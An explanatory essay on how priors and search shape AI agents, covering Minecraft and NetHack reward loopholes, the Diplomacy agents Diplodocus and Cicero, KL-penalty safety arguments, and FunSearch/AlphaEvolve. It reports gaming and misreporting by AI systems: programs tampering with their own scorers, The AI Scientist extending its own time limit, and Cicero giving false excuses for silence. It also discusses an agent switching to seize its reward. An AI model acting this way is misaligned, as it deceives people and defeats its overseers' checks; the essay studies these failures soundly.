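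The agent with extra training on early play did not fall into this trap. The researchers attribute this to a stronger habit of crafting properly. Before any reinforcement learning, the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, and the extra training raised this 2.5 times. A false table earns 1 point, the same as a real one. But a real table leads to a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, which are worth up to 4 points together, and then to iron ore, which is worth up to 4 more. An agent that gets this far often enough learns that the false table leads to less reward, while one that seldom crafts properly has little chance to learn this.

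Dharna and colleagues' account differs from the original paper in two details. They describe the successful model as pretrained only on the first minutes of play, whereas Baker and colleagues took the full foundation model and trained it further on videos of early play. So the successful agent had the same knowledge as the other one, with more emphasis on the beginning of the game. Dharna and colleagues also write that the trick kept the other agent from learning even what it needed for a pickaxe, but that agent mined iron ore, which takes a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues say it got no further because the foundation model was very unlikely to smelt iron, even with the materials in hand. The trick may have slowed the agent down, but it is unclear how much of the gap between 13 and 25 it explains.

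The agent that started from a random network seems never to have used the trick, probably because it hardly ever had anything to craft. An agent that started from the human prior could find both the loophole and the proper way of crafting, and a little more training on the relevant part of the game was enough to make it favour the proper way.

DreamerV3, a system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, later found diamonds without any human data. Like the *Doom* system, it trains its agent inside a learned model of the game, but it keeps collecting data from real play and correcting the model, so an agent that exploits one of the model's mistakes soon produces the data to fix it. Its task was also much easier, because blocks broke faster and a single action could craft an item without any dragging with a mouse. The result therefore doesn't show that search can make up for 60 bits of missing prior,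 because the designers had removed the need for most of them.

### The Oracle in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with hundreds of kinds of monster and levels that change from game to game. In one standard test, an AI agent has to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent gets a reward only when it stands next to the Oracle, so an agent without prior knowledge has almost no chance of ever getting the reward.

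Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to reward progress along the way. NetHack often prints short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed Llama 2, Meta's language model, 500,000 pairs of these messages and asked which of the two was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 was

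e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A message that scores one point higher than another would be preferred about 73% of the time. The agent earned a message's score divided by N³, where N was the number of times it had seen that message in the current game. The second occurrence was worth an eighth as much as the first, which kept the agent from repeating one rewarding event indefinitely. Messages that scored below the median earned nothing.

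Llama 2's broad knowledge was used to evaluate play, while the agent started with no prior knowledge of which actions to take. Llama 2 had no access to the screen and did not choose actions. Its preferences gave the agent feedback on partial progress. An agent trained only on these preferences got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

On the Oracle task, agents with only the task's own reward made no meaningful progress, and neither did agents with other exploration bonuses. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. The researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

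The agent had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat it, which made the agent hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster look like another, randomly chosen one. The agent then stood next to a monster without attacking it, and if the monster looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. There are about 380 kinds of monster and the appearance changes every turn, so standing next to one monster for 137 turns gives a 30% chance that it will look like the Oracle. The trick therefore requires a character that is good at staying alive.

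This explains why earlier agents had not found it. An agent has to survive for thousands of turns to meet a yellow mold. Motif rewarded agents for killing monsters and exploring, and the messages it scored highest included the game's questions about whether to eat a corpse on the floor. So Motif directly encouraged one of the steps, although the researchers' prompt didn't mention hallucination or the Oracle and even gave going downstairs as an example of progress.

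D'Oro, in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, stresses that the behaviour came from combining two rewards that each produced sensible play when used alone. It also depended on the wording of Llama 2's prompt. When the researchers changed the prompt to call the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and to ask the model to comment on its uncertainty, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle.

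### Do foundation models make loopholes worse?

Dharna and colleagues claim that foundation models have not solved the problem of loopholes and can "supercharge" it. In both Minecraft and NetHack, the agent with prior knowledge found a loophole that agents without it had missed. These results refute some people's hope that training on human writing would by itself give models enough common sense to avoid loopholes and do what the designers meant.

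But the same knowledge also made it possible for the agents to find the intended solutions. Extra training on early play led the Minecraft agent to craft properly, and a new prompt got the NetHack agent to go downstairs. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that success didn't count during a hallucination, Motif still solved it, but less often. A more capable agent can find more loopholes and more proper solutions, and which one it learns may depend on small details of its training.

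Another result in *Motif* is evidence against the claim. A NetHack character starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills the agent could score. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in 33.4% of games, with large differences between training runs, and still got a higher score. Few players would kill their pet for the points, so here the language model's knowledge made an unwanted strategy less common.

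The effect of model size gives some support to the claim that broader knowledge helps agents find loopholes. In Motif, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led agents to the Oracle far more consistently than the 13-billion and 7-billion versions. If those agents also relied on hallucination, the more knowledgeable model made the loophole easier to find. But neither experiment isolates breadth of knowledge. The Minecraft prior covered only one game, and Motif used its language model's broad knowledge only to score messages.

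ACES, a system for writing programming puzzles, is a better example of broad knowledge providing the loophole itself. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required, with the goal of covering every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. A system without language could not have used this loophole. FunSearch, which also has a language model write programs, encountered tampering with its scorer.

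The word "can" in the claim is therefore justified, but these cases don't show whether foundation models usually make loopholes worse.

### Who could have seen these coming

Most of these cases do better on the listing test than their fame suggests. The programmers who wrote the boundary in the StarCraft software knew that the built-in player took over beyond it. Any experienced NetHack player knows that hallucination changes how monsters look. Layzell had already listed mains hum. The walking-robot team had considered a gait with no foot contact but ranked it too low and dismissed it. Nobody had combined these facts with the reward and asked what an agent would gain from them.

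A domain is closed only if both its actions and their effects are limited. The StarCraft agents chose from a short menu of commands, and someone could in principle have listed every setting of Layzell's switches, but those actions had surprising effects outside the part of the system that the designers were thinking about.

Nobody recorded a forecast for the ranking test, and past experience would have been a poor basis for one. Before Motif, researchers had good reason to expect that agents would not exploit the Oracle task, because no agent had. That expectation was wrong for the first agent that could survive long enough to do so. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of loopholes just because earlier agents found none.

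The loopholes were easy to recognize once somebody looked at what the system was doing, but the scores did not reveal them. The StarCraft reward rose as it would have if the agents had been learning to fight, and the NetHack agent's success rate looked like a breakthrough. Layzell's circuits are an exception, because looking at them was not enough to understand them all. Bird and Layzell could explain the radio, but they could not fully explain the ten oscillators that worked. Swapping a transistor for a nominally identical one changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit did not oscillate at all.

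## Diplomacy: search held close to human play

In the Minecraft experiment, a penalty for departing from human play kept the agent from forgetting skills it would need later. Researchers at Meta used the same kind of penalty in the board game Diplomacy because a program can do well there only if other people cooperate with it. To get that cooperation, it has to predict what people will do and behave in ways they understand.

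Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. A lone attacker can't normally push out a defender, so players need each other's support. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal.

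In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In the no-press version, also called Gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders. For example, a player may support a neighbour's unit that nobody is threatening, purely to show friendly intentions.

### Why self-play is not enough

In a two-player game such as chess, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of language. Programs that learned to talk only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so they would make poor partners for English speakers. Conventions can differ in the same way in a game without talking,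 so two equally well-trained self-play agents can each look very weak when they play among copies of the other.

An earlier agent, DORA, learned Diplomacy without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version but played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DORA's most probable order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time. Starting from human games doesn't solve the problem either. Paquette and colleagues trained a network to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. Self-play made it stronger against other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated people.

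A program that only imitates people predicts them well but plays worse than they do. The researchers therefore wanted an agent that would plan for itself while staying close to how people play.

### The penalty and what it does to an unusual move

Jacob and colleagues gave each player in their model a fixed *anchor policy* τ, a network trained to predict what a human would do. The player chooses the probabilities π of its actions so as to maximise

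Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from action a, and the number λ sets the price of each unit of divergence from human play. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best choice satisfies

Q(a) − λ · (log(π(a) / τ(a)) + 1) + constant = 0

with the same constant for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

so the player starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

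Suppose humans play an unusual move with probability 0.001, and the move is worth 0.5 more than any of the ordinary moves, which are all equally good. With λ = 0.1, the unusual move's weight is multiplied by e^5, or about 148, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.148. The ordinary moves keep their combined weight of 0.999, so the unusual move's probability becomes 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.999), or about 13%.

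| λ | Factor exp(0.5 / λ) | Probability of the unusual move | Divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 bits |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.7 bits |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 9.3 bits |

A tenfold reduction in λ can turn a move that the player almost never chooses into one that it nearly always chooses. A move with a low prior τ becomes as likely as the conventional moves when its advantage in score is about λ · ln(1/τ), which is 6.9λ for a prior of 1 in 1,000. A higher score, rather than more tries, makes up for the low prior.

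AlphaGo's tree search made a similar trade-off, since its prior mattered less as visits accumulated. In Diplomacy, the value of an action also depends on what six other players do at the same time. The algorithm therefore repeatedly samples an action for every player, updates the average value of each action against the others' choices, and recalculates all the probabilities with the formula. Over many rounds, the players' average probabilities stabilize.

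Jacob and colleagues tested the method against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as accurately as the network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than planning with no penalty. In chess and Go, adding a short search to a network trained on human games also slightly improved its predictions of human moves, presumably because people plan too.

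### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues combined this planner with self-play to train Diplodocus, an agent for the no-press game. They replaced the single λ with a range of values to model a population in which some players stick closely to convention and others play mainly to win. When Diplodocus plans, it assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001.

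At that setting, a move that people play once in 1,000 times needs an advantage of only 0.0007, on a scale where winning scores 1, to become as likely as the ordinary moves. The penalty therefore hardly limits what Diplodocus itself does. On the first turn its λ is higher, at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones. Human play influences Diplodocus mostly through its predictions of what the other players will do. It considers at most 30 candidate actions per player, taken from a network trained in self-play with the human anchor in place. It looks only one turn ahead and uses a value network to judge the resulting positions, so its search during play is much smaller than AlphaGo's.

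The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one agent. The humans knew an agent was playing, but not which player it was. Each player's score was the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so seven equal players would get about 14% each.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo |
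|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games. The smallest λ used in training was 0.0001 for Low and 0.01 for High. BRBot learned to play the best response to the imitation network, as if people played exactly as that network does. The error margins are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. The results do show that Diplodocus is a strong player, and the gap between it and DORA is far too large to be luck.

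### Cicero and its messages

Cicero plays the full game, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a planner similar to the one in Diplodocus, combined with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The language model learned from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages people sent during online games. Its prior is therefore broader than the planner's, which covers only Diplomacy, but the language model doesn't choose the moves.

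The planner predicts what everyone will do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chooses an action for Cicero. The language model then writes messages to fit an *intent*, which consists of the orders planned for Cicero and those sought from the other player. To train it, the researchers labelled every human message in the training data with the orders it implied, using a second model trained on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position. Expert judges found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

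Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Naval Germany, an abandoned homeland and silence

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes both agents in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because a Germany full of fleets did not seem threatening to them.

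In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, gave up its entire homeland, so it could no longer build units. It later recaptured its home centres and finished in an extremely strong position. In a game as Italy, it moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres, normally an act of war, and then made a series of orders that served only to show friendship. Zijlstra started to cooperate and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately attacked.

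Cicero's surprises came from its messages. Its developers had set it up to be honest about its plans, partly because players stop trusting a liar. When it planned to betray someone, its candidate messages revealed the plan, and the filter rejected all of them because they would have helped the victim, who therefore heard nothing. Cicero also went quiet when an ally proposed something that suited it less well. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the message in time, and people usually accepted the excuse the first time. Zijlstra presumes that it had learned this phrase from players who came back after a silence.

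The excuse was false, but the developers' honesty safeguards concerned planned orders, which an excuse about an unread message doesn't describe. Each part of the system probably did what its designers intended, as with the combined rewards in NetHack.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that human priors did not keep either agent from using strategies that experts considered unusually risky. They attribute this to reinforcement learning maximising the average result, while people give extra weight to the worst case. But Diplodocus is a weak test of whether a human prior restrains an agent, because its designers made the penalty for departing from human play in its own moves almost negligible after the first turn. A stronger penalty would have suppressed more of its unusual moves, and would have weakened the agent if those moves were good. The examples are also one expert's recollections of memorable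 games, so they don't show how often the agents used such strategies.

### Does staying near people keep behaviour foreseeable?

There is a good mathematical argument that it does. If an observer predicts an agent's actions using the policy τ, the KL divergence from τ is the average extra surprise per action, in bits, compared with an observer who knows the agent's true probabilities. Limiting the divergence therefore limits the average extra surprise. Jacob and colleagues also proved that their planner's divergence from the anchor eventually falls below the largest possible reward divided by λ. With rewards of at most 1, this limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but 10,000 nats at Diplodocus's setting, which is too large to be a practical limit.

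The same formula appears in the training of language models, where τ is the pretrained model and the reward comes from people's ratings or some other score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it and notes that such training shifts the pretrained model towards reward but otherwise preserves it. If one of two equally good answers is three times as likely as the other before training, it remains three times as likely afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so that training updates the prior instead of replacing it.

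A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor studied in 2016, is a related proposal. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score, keeps the top fraction by probability, say 1%, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the base probabilities. At 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If that distribution is human behavior and people would do something disastrous once in a million times, the quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000.

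A limit on KL divergence is looser for rare events because it applies to an average. A limit of 1 nat allows an action with a base probability of one in a million to reach about 9.5%. It still rules out anything the base policy never does, since giving such an action any probability makes the divergence infinite. Some other measures of distance allow such actions. With a limit of 1% on total variation distance, which counts only how much probability moves, an agent could give a disastrous action a 1% chance even if no human would ever take it.

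### The argument of Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell

All of this assumes that the base policy resembles the people whom the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a model that has learned to predict those people is not a safe substitute for them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A careful predictor cannot be sure what people would do in a situation unlike any in its data, so it gives some probability to acts that they would never commit.
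2. Reinforcement learning can find such an act and make it much more likely.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "work out what earns the most reward and do that".
4. A predictor that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

The difficulty starts with the direction of the divergence. Training a predictor makes KL(people ‖ predictor) small, so the predictor rarely gives a near-zero probability to what people actually do. The limit on the agent makes KL(agent ‖ predictor) small, but keeping both divergences small does not keep KL(agent ‖ people) small. Suppose the agent matches the predictor exactly, and both give a probability of 0.5% to an act that people never commit. Then KL(agent ‖ predictor) is zero and KL(people ‖ predictor) can be tiny, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite.

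Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its prior weight, as each extra bit in a program halves its share of computing time in Levin's search. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there could be a second in which people behave in exactly the same way until some event that has never happened before, such as the first day of 2040, and from then on maximise the agent's reward. The second hypothesis's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which has to cover descriptions of the event and the reward, and a search procedure.

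Until the event happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no earlier data can separate them. Afterwards the predictor still gives the reward-maximising behaviour at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original behaviour. An agent that switches to it therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues. If Δ is 30, the predictor may have given the switch only a one-in-a-billion chance, but 30 bits spread over 10,000 later actions is a per-action average of 0.003 bits, which looks negligible.

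More training data helps very little. The amount of data does not appear in the bound and matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

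They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher, the unmodified Mixtral played a student, and the agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's reply as positive in tone. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which the program rated as neutral and which earned half the maximum reward each time. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

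The first few replies used most of the budget. After that, silence was the natural continuation of the transcript and used almost none. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like the student's. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

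### How much of the argument survives

The experiment supports the claim that predictors leave room for simple behaviour that people would not show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the third step, because the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. It shows that a harmful policy with a low penalty exists, but ordinary training may never find it. Real networks might also give such a policy far less probability than the ideal predictor would, and nobody has measured this for anything as elaborate as waiting for an event and then seizing control of the reward.

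A tight enough budget for an agent's whole lifetime would exclude the switch, but it would also exclude much of what makes the agent useful. An agent that departs from human habits by just 1 bit in each of 1,000 tasks has used 1,000 bits, far more than it may need for one catastrophic change of policy. The budget alone can't distinguish many small improvements from a single switch, but the timing may. In the Mixtral experiment, the agent used so much of its budget at once that a developer who recorded the divergence of every token could look for such a burst. A more capable agent might not make the switch so obvious.

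Cohen and colleagues propose a different predictor. It keeps every hypothesis about people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses remain and give a dangerous act probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the predictor gives it 0. If the true description of the people is among the hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a limit on divergence from the predictor is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people.

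The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. It asks less often as it learns. This answers the theorem, but nobody knows how to compute such a predictor, even approximately, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding everything a person might never do could keep an agent from reaching its full ability.

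The argument has little relevance to Diplomacy itself, because Diplodocus can only give legal orders and a bad prediction only loses it a game. The concern applies to agents in open domains, where a new situation may offer actions whose effects nobody has considered.

### Listing, ranking and recognising the Diplomacy strategies

Each of Diplodocus's orders was legal, so a list of possible orders would have included it. Listing whole plans is harder, since a unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player with ten units has more than 100 trillion combinations in a single turn. Cicero could write almost anything, but any experienced player's list of tricks would have included both silence and the excuse about an unread message. The designers might have foreseen the silence by asking what would happen if the filter rejected every candidate message.

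The ranking test could be unusually precise here, because the anchor policy is a model of human play that gives every order a probability, but the published accounts don't report those probabilities for the German fleets or the English evacuation. Zijlstra says that experienced players learn not to commit so fully to one alliance, which suggests that a beginner might have ranked the German opening higher than he did. Experts had enough facts and computation to find the idea, but they had considered that sort of play and rejected it because they preferred consistent results.

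Even experts found good play hard to recognise. Bakhtin and colleagues showed three experts anonymised games, and one called Diplodocus-Low "Exceptional" while another called it "Very weak". They had seen different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zijlstra understands why the naval opening works and suspects it would improve his average, but he won't play all of it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. He did adopt the habit of running for Scandinavia or Iberia when under attack, and says this helped him match Diplodocus for a long time in one tournament.

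Cicero's excuse is the reverse case, since the people who received it often didn't realise there was a strategy behind it. They had heard the same apology from other humans, so they forgave it.

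## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes and a program selects

In Cicero, a language model wrote candidate messages and separate filters screened them before they were sent. Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach to looking for new mathematics with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In both systems, a language model writes computer programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. Researchers have also measured the quality of the unusual text and ideas that language models produce without an evaluator.

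### Novelty without an evaluator

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured novelty in a way that counts both originality and quality. Originality is the share of a text's word sequences, each four to six words long, that never occur in the model's training data. They could check this because they used OLMo and Pythia, two families of models whose training data is public. Quality is a score from another model, GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

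novelty = 2 · originality · quality / (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Good text copied almost word for word, with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1, scores 0.18. Original nonsense with the two numbers reversed gets the same score.

Padmakumar and colleagues gave five models 250 prompts each across three tasks: finishing a story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with the objects at hand. They compared the answers with human ones by the share of five-word sequences that did not appear in the training data. On the practical problems, human answers averaged 73% and the best model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, averaged 56%. On poetry, the same model averaged 59% and the human lines 36%, a score low enough that some of the human poems may already have been in the training data. The four models without instruction training scored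 below people on average.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, made OLMo-7B's text steadily more original. Beyond a certain point, though, quality fell so fast that novelty, which depends on both, fell too. Asking a model for something novel, or showing it unusually novel examples, also made its text somewhat more original but somewhat worse. Larger models and instruction training improved the balance between originality and quality more reliably. The model's distribution always included unusual text, but sampling more of the improbable part added bad text faster than good.

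Word sequences are a crude measure of originality, since a familiar idea in new words counts as original. Si and colleagues studied the ideas themselves. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), judges in their first study rated research ideas written by a language model as significantly more novel than ideas written by people. But even experts find it difficult to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, so Si and colleagues ran a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), with 43 projects that carried out ideas from both sources. Judges gave scores from 1 to 10 before and after the projects.

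| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.89 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.12 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas led on every measure when judged as proposals but trailed on all of them after the projects were carried out. The final differences are small for a sample of 43 projects, so the evidence is stronger for the fall in the model's scores than for the final ranking. In six of the projects based on the model's ideas, an automatic evaluation replaced the planned human evaluation, but Si and colleagues conclude that such changes explain only a small part of the fall. They think judges of an untried idea often speculate about its results, whereas judges of a finished project can see them.

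Even the novelty score fell by a full point, although carrying out an idea does not make it less new. This may be because a vague proposal leaves readers more room to imagine something new than the finished project does.

Occasionally an idea holds up. The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers, produced hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed studying grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises after long training, by tracking how compressible the network becomes. Dharna and colleagues report that a human team published effectively the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution. But someone reading the hundreds of papers before then would have needed a way to tell that this idea was worth pursuing.

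### FunSearch and the cap set problem

For some problems in mathematics, a program can score a proposed solution exactly and with little computation. One such problem comes from the card game Set, which has 81 cards, each with four features that take one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards without a "set" has 20 cards.

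Mathematicians describe the cards in the game Set as points in a four-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. A "set" is three points on a line, including lines that leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. A *cap set* is a collection of points with no three on a line. The maximum size of a cap set is known only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch had 496.

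*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the number of possibilities in eight dimensions at around 3^1600, or about 2,500 bits. FunSearch searches only for a function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching through collections of points. A short program written by people goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. This always yields a valid cap set, and its size depends entirely on the order. The search starts from a function that gives every point a priority of zero.

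One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The system draws two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high scores and short programs.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, named as version 0 and version 1 of the same function. The prompt ends with the heading of version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new function and measures the cap set it produces. Functions that crash, take too long or give invalid output are thrown away, and the rest go into the database with their scores.

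The database is divided into separate "islands", and each prompt draws on only one, so that an early success doesn't take over the whole database. Periodically, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island.

The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. Its weights stayed fixed during the search, so only the examples in the prompt changed which programs it tended to propose. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one and used about a million samples. Because the evaluator scores every intermediate version, FunSearch can find a long chain of improvements one step at a time.

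FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as C^n in n dimensions. FunSearch also raised the best known lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, using a function evolved for the related problem of combining small cap sets into large ones.

The researchers then read the function and found that it depended on a coordinate's position only through the remainder after dividing by 4, so it gave the same priority to any two points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. They checked that the whole construction had this symmetry, guessed that larger symmetric constructions existed, and restricted the search to those. This raised the lower bound on C to about 2.220, the largest improvement in 20 years. Because C is the base of an exponential, this small increase more than doubles the size that the bound guarantees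 in a thousand dimensions. Mathematicians have also proved that C is at most 2.756, so the problem remains open, although some news reports said a language model had solved it.

Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, so the creativity "was a product of hill climbing in the code space". Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that score better. In his account, the creativity came almost entirely from depth of search. The paper gives this some support, since its results did not depend much on which language model the researchers used.

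But the model needed a lot of code in its training data, because its general knowledge of how programs look made a random change likely to run at all. People also supplied two large reductions of the search space, the greedy program at the start and the symmetry later on. A million samples correspond to about 20 bits, which would have been useless against 2,500 bits if FunSearch had been guessing sets of points. The search worked because large cap sets have short descriptions, which Novikov says was not clear beforehand. Levin's theory penalizes program length for the same reason, since a search can reach only short programs.

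FunSearch also evolved rules for *online bin packing*, in which a program has to put each arriving item in a container without knowing what comes next. It started from the usual rule of choosing the container with the least space to spare and found rules that used fewer containers on standard kinds of test data, which can be useful even if nobody understands them.

### Programs that changed their own scores

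Because the evaluator runs each proposed program, a program can interfere with its own scoring as well as return an answer. Novikov listed several tricks that the team saw over time. Some programs changed the inputs or shared variables that the scoring code relied on. Others returned a type of number that the scoring code was not written to handle, or a degenerate answer, such as a list of identical vectors, that triggered a special case. One program found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it so that its own output would more easily pass as correct.

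Novikov thinks systems are especially prone to exploiting scoring loopholes when a language model writes code that is then run to check whether it is correct. The cap set problem is a closed domain, but the machine that checks the answers is an open one. Drawing a million samples makes a rare discovery likely, but it also makes a rare loophole likely, and the database then copies whichever scores well. FunSearch's model could find a loophole without first understanding the scorer, just by occasionally writing odd code, much as the StarCraft agents wandered off the edge of the map by accident.

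Similarly, when The AI Scientist's experiments exceeded their two-hour limit, it edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. Its developers spotted this easily because the change was a readable line in a file.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is FunSearch's successor. It keeps the same loop but uses much stronger language models and can rewrite a whole file instead of one short function.

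| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function of up to 20 lines, in Python | Up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also instructions, literature and detailed results |
| Effect of a larger model | None | Better results |

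AlphaEvolve pairs Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly generates many candidates, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but occasionally produces better ones. It runs small tests on each new program first, and runs more demanding tests only on programs that do well. The model can also suggest improvements to its own instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

The most publicised result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and nesting his method within itself handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which Novikov and colleagues call the first improvement on Strassen in that setting in 56 years.

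Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One of the improvements was on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions. The method suits problems like this because a computer can check any answer quickly. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle problems that need experiments by hand.

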